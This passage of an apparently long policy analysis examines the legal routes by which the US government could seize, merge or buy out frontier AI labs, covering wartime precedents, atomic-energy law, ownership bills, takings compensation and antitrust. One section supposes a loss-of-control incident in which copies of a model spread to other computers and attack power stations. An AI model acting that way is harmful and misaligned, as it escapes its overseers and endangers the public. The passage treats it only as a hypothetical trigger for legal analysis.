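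In April 1944, Roosevelt seized the Chicago properties of Montgomery Ward, a department-store and mail-order company that had refused to obey federal orders about its workers' union. Soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The 1943 Act covered facilities equipped for manufacturing, production or mining, which did not obviously include shops. The government returned the properties after a union election, then seized others around the country in December. A district judge ruled against the second seizure, but an appeals court upheld it by reading the Act broadly. Government lawyers defending the seizure of an AI lab would probably argue for a similarly broad reading of a statute, since judges have been more willing to stretch a wartime statute than to recognise an unwritten power.

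### How *Dames & Moore* softened the categories

After Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency and froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States. American companies with claims against Iran had obtained court orders holding some of those assets as security. In January 1981, in return for the hostages' release, Carter agreed to cancel those orders, send the assets to Iran and move the companies' claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that Iran owed more than $3 million, sued.

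The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the whole arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). The emergency-powers statute authorised Carter to cancel the court orders and transfer the assets. No statute expressly let him suspend the companies' claims, but the Court approved that too. Judicial Yuan's *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a summary by Taiwan's highest judicial body, gives two grounds: Congress had passed related laws on international crises, and it had long accepted presidents settling citizens' claims against foreign governments. Justice William Rehnquist's opinion treated Jackson's three categories as points on a spectrum, so a president can sometimes benefit from congressional silence.

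Dames & Moore v. Regan helps a president most where Congress has long tolerated the same practice. Presidents had settled foreign claims since the eighteenth century, but they have no comparable record of seizing American companies in peacetime. The company in that case also still had a forum in which to pursue its claim, whereas a lab's owners would lose control of their business.

### Seizing the labs in peacetime to merge them

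If a president ordered the commerce secretary to take over the five labs and combine them, without a war or an accident, the order would probably fall in Jackson's third category. Congress has written narrow laws on when the government may take possession of a plant, and it let the broad requisition power lapse in 1953. A permanent merger would also go much further than Truman's order, which provided for the mills' return.

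The government's best reply is that a lapse differs from a refusal. Congress may have let the power lapse because the fighting in Korea was ending, and it has never voted on whether a president may seize AI companies. That argument might move the order into the second category, but the president would still have no comparable practice to cite. It also means that a president who asks Congress for the power and loses the vote is in a worse legal position than one who never asked.

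A federal court could issue a temporary restraining order within hours, normally for up to 14 days, and then decide whether to grant a longer injunction. In the steel case, the companies won an injunction after 22 days. Anthropic won one in 2026, 23 days after Hegseth signed its supply-chain designation. The labs would have a good chance of getting an order sooner, because the government could not point to an immediate danger.

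A president could avoid much of the legal trouble of a seizure by getting the owners to agree. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the Trump administration's equity stakes, to which companies have formally consented, although some may have done so under duress. A company that has signed a deal is much less likely to challenge it, though consent would not remove every legal problem.

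### Seizing the labs during a declared war

A declaration of war would help the president a great deal, because it would clearly satisfy the "time of war" condition in the industrial mobilisation law. If a lab then refused a valid order for something its facilities could supply, the president could take possession of those facilities with Congress's authority, which would place the seizure in Jackson's first category. It would still be difficult to treat a research lab as a "plant", although the Montgomery Ward case suggests wartime judges might interpret the term broadly.

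Taking possession of the companies to get military work done is different from merging them. The president could argue that the war required their researchers to work as one team, and he could cite the railways as a precedent. But Wilson's statute expressly let him take control of whole transport systems, and no current law expressly gives a president similar power over AI companies. The merger would fall in the second category at best, and in the third if a court read the mobilisation law's conditions as limits on what the president may do.

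Undeclared fighting, such as the conflict with Iran in 2026, would give a president a weaker case for seizure than a declared war would. Truman's lawyers argued that because he had sent troops to Korea, he could seize the means of supplying them. Justice Jackson found this alarming, since a president could then enlarge his powers at home by starting a conflict abroad. Congress last declared war in 1942, so a president is more likely to have to rely on undeclared fighting.

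Judges would be reluctant to interfere in the first few days of a major war. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation partly because of an active military conflict, and that case concerned only purchasing. A court might leave the government in possession of the companies but forbid it to transfer their shares or dissolve them before a full hearing.

### Seizing a lab after a loss of control

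The president would have the strongest case for seizure without a statute after a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot reliably stop it. For example, copies of a model might be spreading through other companies' computers and attacking power stations while the developer refuses to shut down the data centre directing them.

Emergency action against that data centre would probably fall in the second category, as long as Congress had not prescribed a different response. Several justices in the 1952 majority left room for such action. Justice Harold Burton distinguished the steel dispute from an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Clark accepted that presidents have extensive authority in a grave emergency when Congress has laid down no procedure. Frankfurter left open whether a president could order a short seizure that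 would end automatically unless Congress approved it. A careful president would limit the order to the equipment involved and have it expire early unless Congress approved it.

This reasoning does not extend easily to the other four labs. The government could argue that they were building similar systems and might have the same accident, but that is a prediction about future risk, which Congress would usually have time to consider. The incident might make consolidation politically possible within weeks and still not give the president legal authority to impose it alone.

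A judge asked to intervene on the first day would probably let officials disconnect the machines. By the second week, the two sides might be arguing about whether the danger had passed. The steel companies never disputed the government's evidence about the war, but a lab's engineers might know more about their model than the officials. They would also have a financial reason to say it was safe. The judge would need independent technical advice quickly, some of it perhaps classified.

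### Returning a company after someone has copied its weights

Truman could return the steel mills he had seized, but the seizure of an AI lab might be harder to reverse. Officials who controlled the lab could copy its model weights within hours and send them to a military network or a rival lab. An injunction three weeks later could make the government return the offices, bank accounts and original files, but others could still have copies of the model.

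A court could order the government to delete its copies, and officials who disobeyed would risk punishment for contempt. But it would be hard to prove that no copy survived on a classified system. Deletion also would not undo what others had already done with the weights. A rival could have trained its own model on the seized model's answers, and its engineers could have studied the code and remembered what they learned. Money might be the only remedy for that part of the loss.

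Courts can deal with some of this if they act early. When the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the steel case, it let the government keep the mills but barred Sawyer from changing wages or working conditions without the companies' agreement. This stopped him from granting the raise before the justices could decide whether he had the power. A judge in an AI case could leave officials in charge of a lab's building while forbidding them to copy weights or show code to competitors. A neutral custodian could hold a sealed copy if the government feared the lab would destroy the original.

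The risk of copying also strengthens a lab's request for an immediate order. Courts normally grant injunctions only when money could not repair the harm, and Truman's lawyers said that the steel companies could seek compensation later. The justices disagreed, partly because the damage from the government running their businesses would be so hard to measure. A lab could make that argument more easily, since a judge who waited might be unable to restore its secrecy. Getting the order in time would be difficult, because judges are reluctant to block a seizure that is only rumoured, and officials could start copying as soon as they arrived.

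Copied weights would let the government run the current models, but it would lose the researchers and chips needed to build the next ones, so the weights would lose value as newer models appeared. A failed seizure could even work against consolidation. If officials copied five labs' models into a new government project and a court then returned the companies to their owners, six organisations would have frontier models instead of five.

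## What could Congress enact?

Congress could give a president the authority that Truman lacked, and a statute could do much more than an executive order. It could create the supervised developer, transfer the labs' assets to it, ban frontier training everywhere else, set up its oversight and fund it for years. It could also exempt the merger from antitrust law. Congress did something similar in the 1970s, when it created Conrail to take over the lines of bankrupt railways. The Constitution would still apply, so the government would have to pay for what it took, and a ban on publishing research would raise First Amendment problems.

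Oversight depends especially on legislation. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a civilian board of technical experts that could block a government project from training a new model. Staff would have to present evidence of safety at set points, such as before training and before internal use, and work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. She wants Congress to give the board this power. A president could set up a similar board by order, but could also overrule or abolish it.

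### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The closest model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress passed a year after Hiroshima. It moved the bomb programme from the army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A joint committee of Congress had a right to full and current information about the work.

One of the Act's aims was "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The Commission took ownership of all such material in the country, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities could remain privately owned. Companies continued to run the big plants, as they had during the war, but only as contractors.

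The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all information about making atomic weapons or fissile material by default, no matter who had worked it out, until the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release it. Section 11, in the text released by the NSA, barred patents on inventions useful only for those purposes and revoked existing ones with just compensation. Inventors also had to report new discoveries to the Commission.

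The full monopoly lasted eight years. By 1954 Congress wanted civilian power stations, so it rewrote the Act to let private firms build and own reactors under licence, although the government kept title to the fuel for another ten years. The Commission now had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics distrusted that combination, and in 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and split its work between two agencies. A supervised developer whose own board was its only regulator would have the same conflict of interest.

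### How well the 1946 model fits AI

| Provision in 1946 | Nearest equivalent in AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| The state owns all fissile material | The state owns the weights of frontier models | Anyone with access can copy weights, so the state could own them without having the only copy |
| The state owns every plant that could make enough material for a bomb | The state owns every data centre large enough for a frontier training run | The same data centres serve paying customers, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling |
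| Information stays secret until the Commission releases it | Training methods stay secret until the developer releases them | Researchers have already published many methods, and people all over the world know them |
| Weapons inventions get no patents, and owners of revoked patents get compensation | Frontier training methods get no patents | Labs mostly rely on secrecy, so there would be little to revoke; a duty to report new methods would be more useful |

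The biggest difference between the atomic and AI industries is that the government created the atomic one. It had paid for the plants and already owned nearly everything in them, so Congress was mostly moving public property from one agency to another. Hardly anybody outside the programme depended on plutonium. The AI labs have private shareholders, and offices, schools and hospitals use their models every day. A law that simply transferred the labs' weights and data centres would risk interrupting that use on the day it took effect.

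Congress could reduce the disruption by leaving existing models with the companies and reserving only new training above a certain size for the supervised developer. The developer could license approved models to companies, much as the Atomic Energy Commission supplied radioactive isotopes to hospitals. This monopoly would be narrower than the one Congress gave the Commission in 1946, but also harder to enforce, because a company with a licensed model and a large data centre would have most of what it needed to train a better one.

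The secrecy rules cut off Britain, which had worked on the bomb alongside the United States, and Britain tested its own in 1952. A similar law for AI would probably cause a similar problem. It could cut off Google DeepMind's staff in London, as export controls could, and might give the British government a reason to back its own developer.

### Senator Sanders's 50 percent stake

The ownership proposals of 2025 and 2026 are much less ambitious than the 1946 Act. The most far-reaching is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable only in newly issued shares, giving a public fund half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, reducing an investor's 10 percent stake to 5 percent. Whenever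 the company later issued more shares, including to its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. That would include chipmakers and cloud companies as well as AI labs. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work, which is very little time for Alphabet or Meta.

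The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the fund's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. The directors it chose could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The fund would receive half of each class of share, including the special class through which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors. The fund and the Trust would hold equal numbers of those shares and could deadlock.

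Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But the bill bars payouts that would force the sale of shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The payments would therefore depend on the labs becoming very profitable, which is hard to reconcile with Sanders's wish to be able to slow them down.

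The bill has little support. Sanders had no cosponsors when he announced it, Fortune (2026) reported, and *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026) quotes John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, as saying it sounded "communist". The Senate referred the bill to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and in August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that as the last action. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it did pass, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes, companies or shareholders might challenge its constitutionality.

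### Trump, OpenAI and the Intel precedent

Trump has talked about voluntary stakes. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he said public ownership could become "a partnership with the American public" and that he would meet the companies to discuss it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in investment accounts for children. The White House did not explain how it would use any votes that came with the shares.

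In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. CNBC put the stake at roughly $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March, according to a summary quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), a hostile opinion piece. Altman suggested that other AI companies do the same, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The proposal remained a reported offer with no published terms. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details of any AI stakes as of July. The September accord does not cover shares.

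The usual precedent is the government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel, which it acquired in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, mostly in converted grants. The stake came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received an option to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories. The option gives Intel a reason to keep that majority, so even a largely passive stake can influence a company's structure.

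Intel was struggling and needed the money. The leading labs have no comparable grants for the government to convert, so it would have to buy shares, receive them as a gift or compel the companies to issue them. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, notes that stakes in these labs would be the first direct federal stakes in an industry's dominant firms, and worries that the government would start protecting the companies it partly owned.

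### The bill that mentions nationalisation

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model unless they took part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

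The programme would also have to propose options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. This clause would only require a plan. Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out, and the Energy Department could not nationalise anything under this clause alone. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action since the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee. This bill too will lapse on 3 January unless it becomes law.

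Other bills would regulate the labs without changing who owns them. One House proposal, which the Office of Rep. Lieu has publicised, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or stop a dangerous model, though each lab would still decide what to train next. After a loss-of-control incident, a president could then act with Congress's authority instead of relying on the Constitution alone.

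### When does shared ownership become consolidation?

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, like the French state with its banks, owns shares in competing companies without combining them. It invests in thousands of companies and caps its stake in each at 10 percent. Government stakes in every AI lab would amount to consolidation only if they let the government make decisions for several labs together.

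A non-voting stake gives the government a share of a company's profits but no vote on its decisions. It can still change how officials behave, because it gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If the government held similar stakes in all five labs, officials might prefer that the labs compete less fiercely, but the stakes would not give them the power to order it.

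A voting stake of 5 percent, such as the one OpenAI reportedly offered, would not change much either. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they do not normally choose which models a company trains. The government could block a merger only if many other shareholders joined it. A golden share, by contrast, can give its holder a veto over specified decisions, however few shares it owns. A government with a veto over large training runs at every lab could stop any such run, but it could not make the labs share chips or work on the same model.

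The 50 percent stake in Sanders's plan would give the fund far more power. It could block anything that needed a majority of votes. At a company where the candidates with the most votes win, it could also fill every board seat unless all the other shareholders united against it. If Meta's separated AI business kept Meta's share structure, the plan would halve Zuckerberg's majority share of the votes. A company that underpaid the tax would owe enough extra shares to raise the fund's holding to 60 percent, giving the fund outright control.

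The fund could therefore come close to running all five labs, but the bill bars it from running them as one company. The bill requires the commission to promote fair competition, and forbids it to vote its shares in rival companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct or has the effect of coordinating it. These rules would also make it difficult to slow all the labs down. If the commission used its votes to delay one lab's next model, the other labs could overtake that lab. If it delayed all five, a court might well find that it had coordinated their conduct. Congress could turn the bill into a consolidation law by removing the voting restriction and directing the commission to put all frontier training in one place.

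### Monopolising compute

Congress could also leave the companies with their owners but take away their means of training new frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a version that might use the Defense Production Act. The government would compel companies to accept contracts for its own project and direct enough computing power to it that nobody else could train a frontier model. She suggests that a literal reading of the Act might allow this, but notes that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

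A new statute would remove much of the legal doubt and could be simpler. Congress could require a licence for any training run above a set amount of compute, and allow only one licence. The government would then not need to occupy the country's data centres, and companies could keep their chips and go on serving customers with existing models.

The limit would be hard to enforce because the chips used to serve customers can also train models, so inspectors would have to know what a data centre was being used for as well as how large it was. A company might divide a training run between several sites or move it abroad. The limit would also have to fall as training became more efficient. Sanders's bill has a similar problem with its definition of a large model, which starts at 10²⁵ operations, and requires the Treasury to adjust the figure every year. Officials could set the limit too high,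 which would let rivals keep approaching the frontier, or too low, which would stop ordinary research unrelated to frontier models.

A compute monopoly also would not give the government project the labs' researchers, code or unpublished methods. The project would have to hire the researchers and buy the code and methods, or start with one willing lab. Once the other labs' models became outdated, those labs' owners would have a strong reason to sell to the project, and it would be the only buyer allowed to use their code and methods for frontier training.

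## What would the owners have to be paid?

Even as the only buyer, the government could not set a lab's price on its own. The Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use "without just compensation", and courts make the final decision on what is just. Ackerman's plan to pay owners nothing would therefore need a constitutional amendment. The government doesn't owe compensation for taxes, so a court might have to decide whether Sanders's levy, which one industry would pay in shares, is really a tax.

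### What is property, and when has the government taken it?

Most of a lab's value lies in weights, code and unpublished methods, which it protects as trade secrets. The leading case on these is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, from 1984. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. Congress then let the agency use such data to assess rivals' products. The Court held that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property, and that the owner loses that property once others may use the secret. If officials gave a lab's weights to a competing developer, that would probably be a taking, even though the lab kept a copy. The lab would have no such claim over methods it had published.

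Monsanto had a valid claim only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. From October 1978 the law gave companies notice that the agency might reuse their data, and Monsanto kept submitting it. A lab that handed over weights after similar notice would have a weak claim. The voluntary 30-day testing route of 2026, however, comes with confidentiality protections, according to the Cairo Review. If officials gave a national project a model they had received this way, the lab could argue that they had broken an explicit promise.

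A government that occupies a business has usually taken it. Lesser control is harder to classify, and courts judge it with a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a case about the city's refusal to let a railway company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Judges weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The railway lost, partly because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station.

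A resident inspector would clearly not be a taking under this test. A veto over large training runs would probably count as regulation rather than a taking, provided the lab still chose its projects and kept its profits. An order to train the government's model on the lab's machines and share the result with rivals would look much more like a taking.

The "public use" requirement is not much of an obstacle. The Court accepted in *Monsanto* that a taking can have a public purpose even when competitors benefit most directly, so Congress could probably transfer the labs to a merged company with private shareholders. The government can also pay afterwards. If Congress has authorised a taking, judges will not normally block it as long as the owner can sue for compensation under the Tucker Act, an 1887 law on claims against the United States. Owners who could have stopped a president acting alone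 could therefore normally dispute only the price of a taking that Congress had authorised.

### What the payment measures

An owner is entitled to what a willing buyer would have paid. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), Justice Frankfurter explained that only value an owner could transfer to someone else counts. This measure excludes a founder's attachment to a company and any special benefit to the government.

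The case began in November 1942, when the army took over a laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 workers and one of the owners as manager, and returned the plant in March 1946. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year, or $252,000 in all, plus $45,776 for damage to the machinery. The company said it had also lost its customers during the takeover. The Court agreed, by five votes to four, that the government owed compensation for the lost customers if the company could prove what they were worth.

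When the government takes only a building, it doesn't normally pay for lost customers, because the owner can move the business. If it takes over a business to run it, as cities did with private waterworks, it must pay for the business's value as a going concern. A president who permanently took a lab's data centre might therefore owe only the price of the site and equipment, but one who took the whole lab would also owe for its customers and reputation. If he took the data centre for a year and the lab could not rent another, *Kimball* would support a claim for the customers the lab lost.

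The government may also have to cover some of the losses a company makes during a temporary seizure. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a coal mine that the government ran for five months in 1943 to prevent a strike. Officials made the mine's managers act as government agents and put up signs reading "United States Property!", and all nine justices agreed that the seizure was a taking. The mine lost $36,129 under government control, but the company recovered only $2,241, most of it for a wage increase that the government had imposed.

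Four justices thought the government should bear losses like any other proprietor. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have made it pay only for losses it caused. Suppose a lab would have lost $6 billion in six months anyway, and loses $8 billion under government control. Before any rent, the government would owe the full $8 billion under the four justices' rule and $2 billion under Reed's. Reed's narrower view is the safer guide because the judgment depended on his vote.

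Owners can't charge the government for demand that the government itself created. *United States v. Cors* (1949), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a man who bought an old Coast Guard tug for $2,875 in March 1942 and spent about $5,700 repairing it. The government requisitioned the tug that October and offered $9,000, but he wanted $20,000. A lower court put the market price at $15,500 and attributed $5,000 of it to wartime traffic and the government's need for vessels. The Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't be paid for the part due to the government's own need, which it called "hold-up value", and sent the case back for a court to work out how much that was. The ruling didn't exclude general price rises from compensation.

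For a lab, this would exclude any rise in the share price caused by takeover news, and perhaps some of the value of urgent military orders. It would still include the value of selling chatbots and coding tools to businesses, which brings in most of the labs' income.

### Conrail, AIG and the mortgage companies

Conrail is the best American precedent for merging competitors by statute. After eight large railways in the Northeast and Midwest went bankrupt, Congress decided in 1973 to combine their useful parts into one for-profit company. Railways that could recover on their own could stay out, and judges at first excused two of them. The others had to hand over their lines in return for Conrail shares, up to $500 million of federally guaranteed debt and other benefits. A special court would order the transfer first and decide afterwards whether the price was fair. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization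 Act Cases* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because owners could sue for cash if the package was worth too little.

The largest railway, Penn Central, demanded about $12 billion, while the government's opening figure was about $500 million, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 Carter briefing on Penn Central settlement* (2023). The two sides settled in November 1980, more than four years after the transfer, on a valuation of $1.46 billion, according to the same briefing. Interest raised the payment to about $2.1 billion.

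The insurer AIG was close to collapse in September 2008 when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered it an $85 billion loan in return for interest and 79.9 percent of the company. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued for about $40 billion. In *Starr v. United States*, a trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no legal authority to demand the shares. He awarded nothing, however, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. An appeals court threw out the claim in 2017, ruling that it belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue.

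The government also took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies, that month. It used a conservatorship, in which a regulator runs a company without formally buying it. The Treasury supplied capital and received preferred shares and an option to buy 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares. In 2012 the Treasury changed the terms so that it would receive nearly all future profits. By 2019 the companies had drawn about $190 billion and paid back more than $300 billion. Shareholders' takings claims failed, partly because the companies had long operated under a regulator with the power to take them over. But in 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million of the $1.6 billion they had sought for breach of contract.

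None of these companies resembles a solvent lab whose price is rising quickly. The railways were bankrupt, AIG needed the money that week, and the mortgage companies' investors had bought into a business with close ties to the state. OpenAI and Anthropic have lost money too, but private investors have been eager to cover the losses. If that funding disappeared in a crash, a president could offer a rescue on terms like AIG's, and the owners might accept. Until then, the Omaha laundry is a closer legal precedent than any of the big rescues, because its owners had a working business that didn't need rescuing.

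### A bill for three labs

Three of the five labs have, or recently had, a price of their own.

| Lab | Valuation | Date | Weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion | March 2026 | Several months old |
| Anthropic | At least $900 billion | Reported by September 2026 | A lower bound |
| xAI | $250 billion | February 2026, on joining SpaceX | Musk controlled both sides of the deal |

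The three developers with their own price are worth about $2 trillion together, roughly twice the annual defence budget. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are not priced separately from their parent companies. If each of those two were worth somewhere between xAI and OpenAI, the total for all five would be between $2.5 trillion and $3.7 trillion.

A court would make its own estimate rather than copy these numbers. Investors in a funding round buy a small block of new shares, which often carry better rights than the old ones, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares can overstate a company's value. But buyers of a whole company usually pay extra for control, and a 30 percent premium would raise the total for the three labs to $2.6 trillion.

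Congress might prefer to pay in something other than cash. For illustration, assume that the owners receive one of the following:

- Treasury bonds paying 4.5 percent interest.
- Shares in the supervised developer worth $1.2 trillion, less than the labs fetched separately because the developer may hold back products.
- Royalties of $100 billion a year for 20 years, capped at $2 trillion. With future payments discounted at 10 percent a year, these are worth about $850 billion today.

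The last column below assumes that an earlier ban on private frontier training has cut the labs' combined price to $0.8 trillion and that a court accepts that price.

| Payment | Cost if the labs are worth $2 trillion | Cost if they are worth $0.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $2 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| Bonds | $90 billion a year in interest, and the principal later | $36 billion a year in interest, and the principal later |
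| Shares | $0.8 trillion in cash to cover the shortfall | No further cash |
| Capped royalties | $1.15 trillion in cash to cover the shortfall | No further cash |

Bonds are legally the safest substitute for cash. Even some of the investors who challenged the Conrail law accepted that federally guaranteed debt was equivalent to cash. Shares are legally riskier, because the Supreme Court upheld their use in that case as part of a bankruptcy reorganisation and did not decide whether they would be enough in an ordinary taking. The labs' owners would argue that their companies are solvent and that they shouldn't have to invest in a company they did not choose.

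Paying with Conrail shares also saved the government little money. The railways received certificates of value too, which the Treasury guaranteed under *45 USC 746*. For the purpose of redeeming these certificates, another section of the U.S. Code later set the value of Conrail's ordinary shares and one class of preferred shares at zero, unless the special court found otherwise. The government therefore had to cover nearly all of the price. The same could happen with a supervised developer whose job includes turning down profitable products.

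### Would a ban on private training be a taking?

A ban would make the bill much smaller if the government owed no compensation for the ban itself. The case law is fairly favorable to the government. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard in a residential area, although the owner said this cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. In 1958 it refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had shut during the Second World War to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The government had not occupied or used the mines.

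Under the *Penn Central* test, the labs could show enormous economic damage. It is harder to judge whether a ban would upset reasonable expectations for their investment. In *Monsanto* the Court gave companies little protection against new rules in an industry that had long drawn public concern and regulation. Frontier AI has drawn plenty of public concern, some of it from the labs themselves, but not much regulation. The labs could go on selling their existing models. A ban that applied to everyone and rested on evidence of danger would probably not be a taking.

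Exempting a single supervised developer would weaken the government's position on compensation, because banning everyone else would transfer their business to that developer as well as stop an activity. If the developer also used the labs' code, the labs would have a separate claim for that use.

The government also could not count on buying at the lower price. The Supreme Court said in 1961 that officials may not depress a property's value by threatening a project and then pay the reduced price. If Congress passed the ban in March and bought the labs in June, a judge would probably treat the two as one project and restore the $2 trillion price. If the ban stood for years as a separate policy before Congress decided to buy, the government could more easily defend the $0.8 trillion price.

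### Owners who don't fit the simple case

Google DeepMind's value as a separate business would understate what Alphabet loses. When the government takes part of a piece of land, it usually also pays for damage to the rest. Suppose Alphabet is worth $4 trillion and its lab would sell for $500 billion, but losing the lab would cut Alphabet's value to $3.2 trillion because search and cloud computing depend on Gemini. Alphabet would then claim the $800 billion difference. The government could reduce that claim by licensing the models back to Google. It would also need British cooperation to take anything in London, where American condemnation powers don't apply.

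Employees own shares or options in most of the labs. Shares they already hold are property like any other shares, and an option is worth roughly the difference between the share price and the price at which the employee may buy. It is less clear whether unvested equity, which staff receive only if they stay, counts as property too. If the government took every share in the company, it would have to honour or replace the unvested equity to keep the researchers. If it took only the weights and chips, the company would still owe staff that equity but would have little left to give them, and they might recover nothing directly.

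The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26 percent would be worth about $220 billion at the March valuation, or somewhat less after dilution. The payment would make it one of the world's richest foundations, but it would no longer have the company it was meant to guide. It would probably get nothing extra for losing its power over the board, because a charity's ability to steer a company towards its mission has no obvious market price. Anthropic's trustees would lose similar power and receive no money.

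Foreign investors have the same Fifth Amendment rights over property in the United States as Americans do, at least when their countries are not at war with it. Some could also rely on a treaty. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in Anthropic, and the US–Singapore trade agreement requires prompt payment of fair market value and lets investors take a dispute to international arbitration. But the agreement exempts measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and the US government would certainly cite that exemption. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund with stakes in several labs, has no comparable treaty. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, would have to rely on a 1953 treaty with Japan that only the Japanese government could enforce internationally.

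Cloud and chip suppliers could lose a great deal without having a claim to compensation. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. If the government bought OpenAI's shares, the supervised developer would inherit that commitment, and the price of the shares would already reflect it. If the government took only OpenAI's weights and staff, Microsoft would be left with a customer that could not pay. The closest precedent is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). The government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for 1918, and a buyer lost a valuable contract for some of it. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the buyer nothing.

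### Full price, or a discount for public risk?

Owners have a strong claim to the full market price. The compensation rule exists mainly to stop a government from making a few people pay for something that benefits everyone. A discount would also fall on pension savers and employees, and many of the investors bought recently at high prices. If Washington underpaid the owners, investors in other important technologies might expect the same treatment.

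The case for a discount is that a lab's shareholders keep the profits but can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a lab worth $900 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The company could pay at most $900 billion, so the other $9.1 trillion would fall on the public. The public's expected loss is $9.1 billion a year, equivalent to a lump sum of about $91 billion at a 10 percent discount rate, or a tenth of the lab's price. The discount depends on the probability of damage, which nobody can measure well. If it were 1 in 100, the lump sum would be slightly more than the company is worth.

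American law has one partial analogy. When the government takes land beside a navigable river, it doesn't have to pay for the value that the river adds. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to water power on the Savannah River in *Twin City Power* (1956) and to land suitable for a port in *United States v. Rands* (1967), where the owners received about a fifth of what they said the land was worth. The Court reasoned that a private owner can't charge the public for a privilege the government could withhold. But the rule depends on a special federal power over navigable water, and the government has no established equivalent over AI. Courts also don't usually reduce the price of a factory to account for the risks its industry imposes on the public.

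A judge would therefore be unlikely to allow a discount for risk. Congress could get closer to one by making all frontier labs liable for the harm they cause and requiring them to carry insurance. Investors would then subtract the cost of the risk from what they would pay for the labs, and the government could later buy at that lower price, as long as Congress had not passed the law just to make the labs cheaper.

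## Does antitrust law allow competing labs to combine?

Competing labs almost certainly could not merge unless Congress exempted them from antitrust law. They can already share most safety information, but they would run a serious legal risk if they agreed to slow down. If the owners did combine the labs by agreement, taxpayers might pay nothing, because the government owes compensation only when it takes the labs.

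### Sharing safety information

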